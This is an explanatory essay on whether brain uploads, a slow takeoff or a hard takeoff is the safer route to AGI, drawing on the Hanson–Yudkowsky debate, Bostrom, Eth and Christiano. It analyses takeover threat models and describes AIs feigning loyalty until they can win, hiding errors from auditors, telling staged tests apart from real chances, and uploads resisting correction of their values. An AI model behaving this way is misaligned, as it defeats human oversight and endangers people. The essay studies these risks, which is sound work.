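# Uploads, slow takeoff and hard takeoff: which route to machine intelligence is safer?

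## Three routes to machine intelligence and what is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Since the late 2000s, researchers who study its risks have argued about which route to it would be safest, focusing mostly on three. In the first, engineers copy human minds into software. In the second, many AI systems improve side by side over a period of years. In the third, one system becomes far more capable than all the others within days or months. The usual view is that either of the first two would be safer than the third, but people give quite different reasons for each.

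The copying route produces an *upload*, which the technical literature usually calls a whole brain emulation. The Oxford Martin School's notice *Workshop: Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2007) described the goal as "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain". For example, a laboratory might scan an engineer's brain finely enough to record how its cells act on one another, turn the scan into a computer model and run it. If the copy is good, the resulting mind would have the engineer's memories, her short temper and her affection for her children. Because it is also a file, whoever holds it could start ten thousand copies in an afternoon, given enough hardware. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that uploads might generally think about 1,000 times faster than biological people.

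The second route is a *slow takeoff*. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a slow one lasts years and has visible intermediate stages. For example, a dozen companies might sell AI workers, with each year's models taking over more of what accountants, programmers and chemists do, and rivals matching each advance within months. By the time a system appeared that could do great damage, courts, regulators and the public would have spent years dealing with weaker ones.

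A 2008 blog post by Hanson, a sceptic about the third route, illustrates it well. The post, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), imagines a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. If an AI that rewrites its own code replaces the tools, the story becomes a *hard takeoff*, one so fast (days to months) that others have little time to respond or catch up. The loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

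### Where motives come from, and how capability spreads

Comparing the three routes involves two axes. "Upload" names a kind of mind, while "slow" and "hard" describe how quickly events move and how many parties keep up. The participants noticed early on that the two axes are easy to mix up. Hanson used the title "Friendliness Factors" for a list of factors that let one competitor dominate the rest, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the title was needlessly confusing. Yudkowsky used "friendly" to describe what a mind ultimately wants and does, so a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson reworded the offending sentence.

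Eth distinguishes three kinds of AGI on the first axis, the source of motives. Programmers design *de novo AI* from scratch. *Neuromorphic AI* borrows key features of the brain's architecture without copying any one person. An upload emulates one particular brain. Some cases fall between these kinds. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and an upload. A *partial brain emulation* models only part of a brain, or a whole brain crudely, and does not reproduce a working person.

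An upload has the motives of the person scanned, while a de novo AI has whatever motives its design and training produce. Neuromorphic AI may have human-like machinery without anything like human compassion, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom ranked it as the most dangerous of the three in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eth agrees, and plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls, because brain-like designs are messy and hard to direct toward a chosen goal, and then rises steeply near a full copy, which carries human values. Today's language models fit the scheme awkwardly. They count as de novo because they aren't made by scanning a brain, yet they learn from an enormous body of human writing. That writing might serve as a *human motivational template*, meaning any source of motives taken from humans, whether by copying a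 brain, imitating its drives or learning from text. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

The second axis is the speed and spread of capability. Crossing it with the first gives four combinations:

| | Slow takeoff, many systems | Hard takeoff, one leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Motives copied from a person** | The first uploads are slow and costly to run. Prices fall over years and many firms employ them. | The first upload arrives when computers are already plentiful. Its owner starts thousands of fast copies at once. |
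| **Motives not copied from a person** | Several companies' AI systems improve over years, none far ahead of the others. | One AI improves itself for a few weeks and leaves every rival behind. |

The familiar three-way comparison leaves out the top right cell and tends to put every upload in the top left. The two cells differ largely in their *hardware overhang*, the computing power that already exists when a new kind of mind first runs. If brain scanning is the last required technology to be ready, the overhang may be large. The 2008 debate also covered this possibility, in chapters including Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" by Carl Shulman, a guest contributor.

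The speed of a takeoff also does not necessarily determine how widely power is spread. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every few months, which most people would call fast, but he rejects the idea that one project would get far ahead of the rest. Conversely, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo titled a 2019 post "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage is relative to what everyone else has, so a weapon that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. Eth warns against confusing a takeoff, which is a rise in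 intelligence, with a takeover, which is a seizure of power, because the first can happen without the second.

### Two ways of timing a takeoff

According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Later writers have mostly used shorter timescales, so a four-year takeoff, which Bostrom would call moderate, is now usually called slow.

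In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, mainly because he thought weaker versions of a powerful AI would come earlier and already be very useful.

Passing this test does not require events to feel slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, works through a simple case. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is just AI output plus human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Setting human output at 1 and holding it constant gives these figures:

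| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Between year 0 and year 4, world output grows by a factor of about 1.98, and a little ordinary growth in human output raises that above 2. The first one-year doubling comes right after, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the growth rate looks entirely normal in year 1 and the economy is doubling annually four years later. Annual tripling of AI output is roughly the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grew fivefold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only a third of human output. World output would have risen by little more than a third in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count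 as fast.

Bostrom's calendar measure and Christiano's economic test can disagree because they cover different periods. Bostrom's measure starts when AI reaches about human level, while much of what Christiano's test measures happens earlier. Suppose that ordinary commercial AI doubles world output over four years, and that a laboratory's new system then goes from human level to far beyond it in a week. This takeoff is slow by the economic test but fast by the calendar. Or suppose that AI takes six years to go from human level to far beyond it, while regulation keeps it out of most workplaces. When the rules change, output doubles within a year. This takeoff is fast by the economic test, even though the calendar measure gives years of warning.

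Output is also a crude measure. If AI makes half of all goods much cheaper and leaves the other half nearly as expensive as before, measured output is nearly the same whether the cheaper goods fall in price tenfold or ten-thousandfold. The test also gives no clear answer if output never doubles in a single year. That could happen because AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, or because a hostile system takes control before the economy has had time to grow.

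Other measures try to avoid these problems. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could automate all of them. Ajeya Cotra, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure how fast physical technology advances once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human rate, fields such as batteries and robotics make per calendar year. On the fast view Cotra describes, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months through better software alone, a *software intelligence explosion*, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop also depends on factories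 and chip plants, and the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics about AI risk expect no takeoff at all. Her measure ties speed to power. A six-month lead in AI probably gives a decisive strategic advantage if it becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, but probably doesn't if it becomes a lead of one year.

The vocabulary also causes confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, another forum post, argues that readers will take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off, although people who expect a slow takeoff often expect large changes sooner. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes speed from continuity, since a takeoff can be fast and still follow a smooth, predictable curve.

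### How the comparison arose

The idea of runaway improvement in machine intelligence is older than the distinction between routes. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he repeated the argument and added that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. That requirement allows for both neuromorphic AI and de novo AI, as they were later called.

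In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog who would come out ahead in an intelligence explosion. Hanson expected brain emulation to transform the economy, with gains spread over many parties. Yudkowsky gave more weight to a single AI that improves itself until it can take over the world. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help in building better tools. The team produced the mouse and working hypertext, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anyone. Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He argued that this, along with the way early wins compound, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

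Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at an event hosted by the trading firm Jane Street. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) records the motion that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson claimed a win on the shift but put little weight on it, because contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. The motion concerned the spread of capability and did not address the first movers' motives.

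The preference for uploads dates from about the same period. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Anders Sandberg of Oxford presented a technical roadmap for brain emulation. Reason magazine's report on the event described building on uploaded brains as one way to get AI that is friendly to humans. A workshop followed, and Anna Salamon of the Institute informally polled its participants. She reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the "vast majority" thought brain emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. In one later recollection, every attendee wished for uploads first; in another, almost everyone did, including Hanson and Yudkowsky, except people who were themselves building AGI.

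This near-unanimity should not count for much. The poll was informal, the participants had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject, and one person who took part in the discussions attributed the wish mainly to fear of a hard takeoff and only a little to optimism about uploads. On that reading, the participants were comparing well-behaved uploads (the top left cell of the table) with a runaway de novo AI (the bottom right), so their preference is weak evidence about how uploads compare with a slow takeoff of de novo AI. At a workshop after the 2011 summit, by contrast, the participants' best guess was that humanity should not speed up the technology behind brain emulation, since doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner.

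The two workshops do not contradict each other, because uploads could be safer if they came first even if research on them is a bad bet. Eth explains that much of the neuroscience that leads towards uploads also leads towards neuromorphic AI, the kind of AI that Eth and Bostrom fear most.

### What "safer" can mean

People who call one route safer may have different disasters in mind. The most severe is extinction. Another is loss of control, in which people survive but AI systems that nobody can remove make the decisions that matter. A third is a seizure of power by a few people whose AI does exactly what they tell it. The last is harm to the new minds, if they can suffer.

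Katzke and Futerman (2024) show in *The Manhattan Trap* why it helps to keep such dangers apart. They argue that the assumptions behind an American race to build superintelligence, especially the assumption that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, also imply three separate risks: loss of control, the undermining of liberal democracy, and war between great powers. The war could come before any system takes off, if a rival state would rather fight than lose. A project could therefore end in catastrophe even if its AI were perfectly obedient.

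How safe a single dominant AI seems depends largely on which disasters one counts. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a scenario in which the first self-improving AGI cripples its rivals and has the world at its whim. The essay expects a valuable future if that AI is aligned with humanity's collective interest or with "some reasonably selfless human", and extinction or worse if it is not. But rule by one selfless human, however pleasant, is a seizure of power by one person, so a reader who worries about tyranny may not call it a success, even though someone concerned mainly with extinction will.

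In the world Hanson forecasts in *The Age of Em*, as Eth summarises it, uploads do almost all the work and market forces select the most profitable ones for copying. Someone who regards an uploaded person as human can say that humans still control such a world, while someone thinking of the biological people left outside the labour market may well say that they have lost control. The uploads, if they are conscious, also have interests of their own, and their owners can copy them, rent them out and delete them. Hanson titled one chapter of the 2008 debate "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". The upload route could therefore do well at avoiding extinction but lead to new minds being treated badly, and a single ranking of the three routes can't settle how to weigh one against the other.

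The evidence is also uneven. Nobody has yet made a human upload, so the case for trusting one rests on argument and on scenario studies of how a society of uploads might work. Neuroscience offers evidence on whether anyone could build one before other AI arrives. Experiments can already test whether AI trained on human text acquires human motives, and how AI agents behave in groups. Evidence on the pace of takeoff includes mathematical models of self-improvement, measurements of how much AI speeds up work inside the companies that build it, and forecasts by people who follow the field.

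## Arguments that minds copied from humans would be safer

The case for uploads starts with the difficulty of giving goals to an AI built from scratch, since nobody knows how to write down what people value. Eth calls explicitly programming concepts like fairness or happiness a "Herculean task". Copying a person avoids this task. If an engineer's upload wants roughly what the engineer wants, it has tolerable values as well as the engineer's skills, and nobody has to understand those values well enough to code them.

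Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, builds a longer argument on this idea. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An upload inherits the values of the person copied, so nobody has to specify values from scratch.
2. People are a "relatively known quantity". We have long experience of how they behave, so much of the safety work can happen before the first upload exists.
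3. Uploads are easy to copy and can run fast. A project that gets them first can do a great deal of thinking before its rivals catch up.
4. More thinking by trusted people makes it likelier that the AI they eventually build will be safe.
5. So humanity has better odds if uploads come before other advanced AI.

For the third step, Salamon uses the example of the atomic bomb, which by her count the United States had four years before the next country. A project with a four-year lead and uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 years to design safety measures. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more extreme version, in which a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed gives the uploads 50,000 years.

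The fourth step matters because Salamon does not think the world could stop at uploads. She argues that emulation is "not a stable state", since if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it faster. Owners could also try out variations on an upload's brain or education and copy whichever worked best, and the copies of a single person might take over through business or hacking. She lists the states that would last as human extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a controlled one, and considers business as usual unstable too. She still thinks that passing through a world with uploads probably makes the good outcome, a controlled explosion, more likely. Most of the benefit would then depend on what the uploads do in that interval, which might be short.

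Uploads could help make later AI safer. Salamon suggests that fast copies could monitor less humanlike systems, and that they would favour theory over brute force. Faster computers give biological researchers more computation for each hour of thinking, so they can use it in place of understanding a problem. Uploads would speed up along with the computers, so they would not gain this extra computation. Eth adds that fast uploads could supply far more of the human feedback from which an AI could learn human values. Supporters of "digital people" also argue that a world full of them would have less reason to build other AI and more practice at policing large computers. This argument is weaker, because digital workers would also speed up economic growth, which would bring more money for AI research.

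The argument still motivates work on emulation. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) presented emulation as a way to make "human-aligned software intelligence", and noted that some people had considered speeding up its development because they expected AGI to arrive earlier than they had thought.

### One researcher, a thousand copies

Suppose a project scans a careful AI safety researcher, starts 1,000 copies of her and runs each at 100 times human speed. In one calendar month each copy lives through 100 months, or about 8.3 years, so together they put in about 8,300 researcher-years. A field of 300 biological researchers would need almost 28 years to put in the same time.

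The figure overstates the gain. The copies start with the same training and the same blind spots, so the thousandth copy adds less than a thousandth colleague would. Experiments that run on outside equipment do not speed up either, so a copy running 100 times faster than a human would experience a one-day experiment as a 100-day wait. The project might get much of the benefit if its work is mostly reading, proving and arguing, but the extra speed helps little if the work is mostly waiting for results.

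The copies' speed also means that in practice they have to supervise themselves. For a copy, almost two years pass between weekly meetings with the project's human managers, and four days pass while a manager takes an hour to answer a question.

Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning dangerous in each year of its own life, which would be a good record for a human employee in a position of trust. Over 8,333 copy-years, about eight copies would be expected to turn dangerous, and if the cases are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 4,000. Eight dangerous copies in a thousand may be manageable if the others notice them. But the copies come from the same brain and are in the same situation, so whatever turns one of them dangerous could turn nearly all of them at once, leaving few to object.

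The researcher must therefore go on caring about safe AI more than about her own survival or her copies' power. She must keep reporting results that embarrass her and still accept an order to stop. This requires that she was trustworthy before the scan, that the scan captured her motives as well as her skills, that those motives last through eight very strange years, and that whoever runs the computers doesn't tamper with them.

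### Whether a copy keeps the motives

An imperfect copy of a human brain might keep the person's skills but lose their motives. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true upload would be mostly aligned with human values and that running one would probably be worth the risk, but warns about copies that are only nearly right. Some features of a brain, such as the slow changes in cells that accompany learning, are much harder to measure than others. A team would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole thing performed well. It is easier to find a component that works than the one the human brain uses, so the substitute learning rules might gradually produce a more alien mind. A short interview would not reveal the problem, because the copy might behave just like a person for the first 30 seconds.

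The first emulation might also not be a copy of any particular person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma in 2080, when uploading a specific individual is still far out of reach. Emma starts as an average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and her makers adjust her by trial and error, for the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, before she can think coherently. Bradley and Saad wrote the story to raise ethical questions, not as a forecast. But if the first working emulation were made this way, it would not have inherited any particular person's values, and the first step of Salamon's argument would fail.

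Eth replies that brains tolerate small errors, and that psychology and psychiatry provide ways to screen an upload for antisocial tendencies. Some supporters go further and argue that any copy good enough to do useful work would also have motives close to the original's. That claim looks too strong, since an injury to the frontal lobes can leave a person's measured intelligence largely intact and still make them reckless or callous. The screening Eth proposes might catch such cases, but it would work less well against slow drift, which would appear only after the copy had passed its tests.

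### Whom to copy

An upload that perfectly copies an untrustworthy person will be untrustworthy too. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls the inheritance of human motives a "double-edged sword", because those motives may include aggression and a desire for power. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends a rigorous selection process for the first candidates, who should be of a suitable age and free of brain injury and mental disorder. These conditions are sensible, but many tyrants would have met them, so they are not enough to ensure that an upload is trustworthy.

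Eth is fairly optimistic that the first people uploaded would be ethical. Eth argues that, given the stakes, more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and that the first choices would probably follow a good deal of public debate. That seems right if a public body chooses, but a company or an army would also look for loyalty, and a rich founder might choose himself. Eth accepts that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded, and that market selection could later outweigh any early preference for good character.

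Uploads could be tested more thoroughly than biological people, who can't be copied and who remember earlier tests. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes putting copies of one saved mind through psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the emulation software directly. A project could tempt a thousand fresh copies in different ways, such as by leaving a safe unlocked, and none would remember the others' tests. It could then put to work new copies that begin in exactly the state it tested.

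However, the tests cover only situations that the testers can stage. The situation that matters most is a real chance to seize control of the world. The candidate knows that she is an upload and that projects test their uploads, so if she behaves well when offered such a chance, she may be honest or she may have guessed that the offer was fake.

### Speed, isolation, power and editing

A researcher who behaves well may behave differently when emulated as a thousand fast minds in a data centre. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one of the standard reasons for doubt is that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its environment and abilities differ so much. The change in environment and the change in abilities create different pressures, though, and need different remedies.

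Speed and isolation affect a copy through the odd experiences it accumulates. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time, before its values can diverge, and starting a fresh one from the saved state. In the example, resetting every copy after a week of its own life would mean deleting about 435,000 copies in the month. Keeping the researcher's motives fixed in this way would also limit her learning and defeat much of the purpose, because if she forgets everything each week, she can build only on what she can read in her notes. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a copy has learned something useful. But the new version has also had experiences that the original tests did not cover, so the project must test it again.

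The reset scheme also needs a person who would agree to it. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Someone else might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. Either way, the project would select for an unusual attitude to death, and willingness to die for a cause does not guarantee that the cause is good.

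The most familiar danger is that uploads would abuse power, as people often do. Supporters answer that uploads should be compared with an AI whose goals might have nothing to do with human life. Hardly anyone, given enormous power, would want everybody else dead. This is a good reply to the worry about extinction, but it does much less to answer the worry about tyranny, which ordinary human motives have produced many times.

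Editing an upload is riskier than speeding it up because editing changes the brain itself. Eth expects uploads to avoid modifications that would turn them into agents they did not want to be, but they may be unable to. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", and uploads who alter a system they don't understand may change their own values by accident, then approve of the change because of their new values.

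Bostrom proposes giving each new enhancement to only a few copies at first and having a panel of unenhanced copies study them before any others receive it. In his example, ten copies take the enhancement and the other 990 judge the result. If the ten seem corrupted, they lose any say in important decisions. Bostrom acknowledges that the panel can check its tests only on minds at its own level but has to apply them to smarter ones, which may hide what they want. Small steps and long trials help, but a project in a race may not want to take the time.

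However, a project does not have to edit the minds it uploads. An unmodified researcher running at 100 times human speed would already be very useful, and fewer things could corrupt her motives than an enhanced researcher's. The case for uploads is strongest when it relies only on running them faster and making more copies.

### The people in charge, and whether they could correct an upload

Whoever runs the hardware controls the copied mind. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, notes the concern that an emulated person's mind might run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about their interests. This control could also harm other people. Salamon remarked that "Big Brother" could restore saved copies to keep an upload's goals the way it wanted them. Shulman calculated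 no odds, but described how a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one loyal mind, perhaps one copy for every other resident, and replace them before their loyalty faded. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Uploads have little advantage over an obedient AI as a safeguard against monstrous orders. Some uploads might refuse such orders, as human soldiers and officials sometimes do, but an operator who can test saved copies can discard the ones that refuse. The methods that make an upload's motives reliable therefore work just as well for a bad operator.

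Even if the operators are decent, the upload itself could go wrong, and a copied person may be no easier to correct than an AI. Like most people, she would want to stay alive and would probably resist attempts to rewrite her values. The available tools are also crude. Bostrom mentions the digital equivalent of drugs, but leaves open whether this could adjust motives precisely enough to keep an upload safe as it became superintelligent. With an AI built from scratch, engineers could at least try to make it easy to inspect and change.

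The best reply is that operators can restore an earlier copy without understanding how the brain works, provided they notice the problem while they are still in control. Eth thinks they probably would still be in control, because the brain's messy structure limits how fast an upload could improve itself, and because the world already holds seven billion human-level minds, none of which has taken over. That comparison fits one upload running at ordinary speed, but not a thousand fast copies with shared aims, since none of the seven billion could copy themselves or think 100 times faster than their opponents.

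Bradley and Saad also object to the methods of control on ethical grounds. They argue that if an emulation merits moral consideration, confining, watching or deceiving it, or modifying its goals, is likely to wrong it. They infer a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone resolves these problems, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible. The objection applies to any AI that might have interests of its own, but it is especially awkward for supporters of uploads. They trust the researcher's copy because she is a person much like the original, which is also why staged temptations and weekly deletion could wrong her.

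Bostrom suggests using uploads who volunteer and can withdraw at any time, housing them comfortably, and storing those who withdraw with a promise to restart them later under better conditions. These measures take money and time, so a project facing close competition might drop them. That would be risky as well as wrong, because a mistreated upload has a reason to turn against the people in charge.

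### How Bostrom and Eth rank the three routes

Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AI last for safety, partly because it might lack human compassion and partly because engineers can copy parts of the brain without understanding them. Building a mind from scratch generally requires a reasonable understanding of how it will work. Uploads can also be made without that understanding, but they come with human motives. Bostrom is comparing averages, and he allows that some de novo designs would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones. A 2017 proposal described in *AGI Safety Literature Review* instead favours brain-inspired designs, because knowledge of human drives would help designers anticipate dangers and plan the AI's training. That knowledge is useful only if the machine's drives resemble ours, which Bostrom thinks nobody should assume.

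Bostrom is much less sure how uploads compare with AI built from scratch. He considers three supposed advantages of uploads. The first is that their abilities would be easier to understand. He finds some merit in this, but adds that we cannot tell from what a person can do today how that person will respond to enhancement. The second is that uploads would have human motives, which he thinks might provide only limited safety. The third is that their takeoff might be slower, but he sees no clear reason to count on this.

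His main argument concerns a second transition. De novo AI can eventually become more powerful than any upload, so a world that gets uploads first still has to survive the arrival of de novo AI later. Let *u* be the risk of catastrophe when uploads arrive and *b* the risk when de novo AI arrives afterwards. The total risk is *u* + (1 − *u*) × *b*. Some invented numbers show how the comparison can go either way:

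| Path | Risk from uploads | Risk from de novo AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI first | none | 20% | 20% |
| Uploads first, and they help a lot | 8% | 10% | 17.2% |
| Uploads first, and they help a little | 8% | 15% | 21.8% |

With these figures, uploads would have to cut the later risk from 20% to below about 13% to lower the total risk. Bostrom expects uploads to reduce the later risk somewhat, but finds it very unclear whether the reduction would outweigh the added risk of the first transition.

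Eth's J-shaped curve ranks uploads above de novo AI. Eth thinks that *u* in the table is small, because early uploads would have roughly human ability, and that *b* falls a long way, because smart and ethical uploads would build the de novo AI. If they could not build it safely, biological researchers would be even less likely to succeed. This last point holds only if the uploads work under conditions at least as good as those today's researchers would have. Eth concedes that a highly competitive upload economy might produce a tighter race, in which firms treat safeguards as a luxury.

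Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* bears on how large *b* is without uploads. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses, and Carlsmith suggests that AIs with alien motives might be safe in a similar way. If so, inheriting human values matters less than Salamon and Eth suppose. But Carlsmith also thinks it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances to take control. On this view, uploads still have an advantage, though a smaller one, and it depends on whether a copied person would turn down the same chances more dependably.

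Both rankings compare finished technologies. Eth recommends working on uploads only if the work does not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI arrives first. A workshop described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* rated emulation as potentially the most impactful way for neuroscience to help with AI safety, but also the least feasible.

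## Arguments that a gradual takeoff with many systems would be safer

Unlike the case for uploads, which depends on where a mind's motives come from, the case for a gradual takeoff makes no assumption about motives. Its supporters accept that some AI systems may have bad ones, but argue that people would be more likely to notice in time and to survive their mistakes if the takeoff were gradual.

### Why people fear a hard takeoff

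Engineers usually learn from failure. If a bridge falls, they study the wreck and build a better one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working at the "first critical try", the first time that a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He thinks the problem is so hard because people can't fail and try again. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

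Yudkowsky also expects engineers to learn too little from weaker systems. They can safely train only systems that are too weak to kill them, so they must hope that good behaviour carries over to systems that could. Some faults may appear only in those stronger systems. A strong AI might gain much more than a weak one by pretending to be loyal, and an AI faces a real choice about overthrowing its makers only once it could succeed. If ability rises quickly, many such faults could also appear at once, leaving no time to deal with them one by one.

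The other fear is that one system gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. In Bostrom's example, a project has a six-month lead in a takeoff that lasts a year and speeds up towards the end. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival gets to the fast part.

### What weaker systems can reveal

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. For example, before any AI can run a chemical company alone, there should be one that can run it with a manager's help once a day, and before that one that needs help every hour. Each would already be worth a lot of money. By the time anyone had an extremely powerful AI, rivals and armies would already have systems nearly as good.

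The usual counterexample is the human brain. It is not hugely different from a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies work on making AI useful at every stage. This is a good reason to expect fewer sudden jumps, but they could still happen, since a missing component can make a nearly finished machine worthless. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about their debate, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

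Hanson thinks progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which leak out through trade, copying and people changing jobs. Britain industrialised first and grew rich, but other countries bought its machines, hired its engineers and caught up. If AI progress is like this, a project that keeps its work secret also cuts itself off from most of the world's improvements. The argument is weaker if a few large insights matter most, or if the leading AI can produce more improvements than everyone outside the project.

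If Christiano and Hanson are right, people will see faults while they still do little harm. Suppose that AI bookkeepers learn to hide their errors from auditors in the first year of a takeoff. Some firms lose money, researchers find out how the deception works, and by the third year every developer tests for it. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith 2024) ties the first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. Before then, Carlsmith notes, people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from those attempts. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough but less dangerous conditions.

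Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replies with the example of a different space mission. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 after years of planning, with experience of earlier probes and an excellent knowledge of the physics. It lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. Yudkowsky argues that what experiments teach people may not be enough, just as watching how a man handles ten dollars does not show whether to trust him with a billion.

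He answers people who take comfort in gradual change with the example of the French defence against Germany in 1940. The French command expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. The Germans came through faster. Their invasion was gradual, since they arrived one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its fortifications between one battalion and the next. A slow takeoff is therefore slow enough only if people can correct faults faster than new ones become dangerous. Four years might be enough to fix a fault that takes a month to understand, but not one that takes ten years.

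Both sides accept that experiments on weaker systems help and that some later failure could be final. They disagree mostly about how much of what people learn will still apply to the stronger system, and analogies with space probes cannot settle that. A gradual takeoff also helps more with some faults than with others. It gives people many chances to correct a system that cheats on tests or blunders, because such a system will probably do so early and often, but far fewer chances to correct one that behaves well until it can win.

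An AI that wants to take over cannot rehearse the attempt. If it waits until it is strong enough, its developer may replace it with a newer model that has different goals, but if it acts early, it may fail in public. This dilemma is much worse for the AI in a takeoff with a new model every few months than in one where a single system becomes unbeatable in a week.

### Whether institutions would use the time

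Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expect safety research to improve in two ways if takeoff is slow. Researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also grow, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change or beyond, and could lead to hundreds of times as much safety research as people had done before.

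They advise people who can influence the speed of takeoff to push for a slow one, and people doing technical research today to prepare mostly for a fast one. In a fast takeoff, little other work would get done in time, so each early contribution would count for more. The two recommendations are compatible because preparation is still needed in case the push for a slow takeoff fails.

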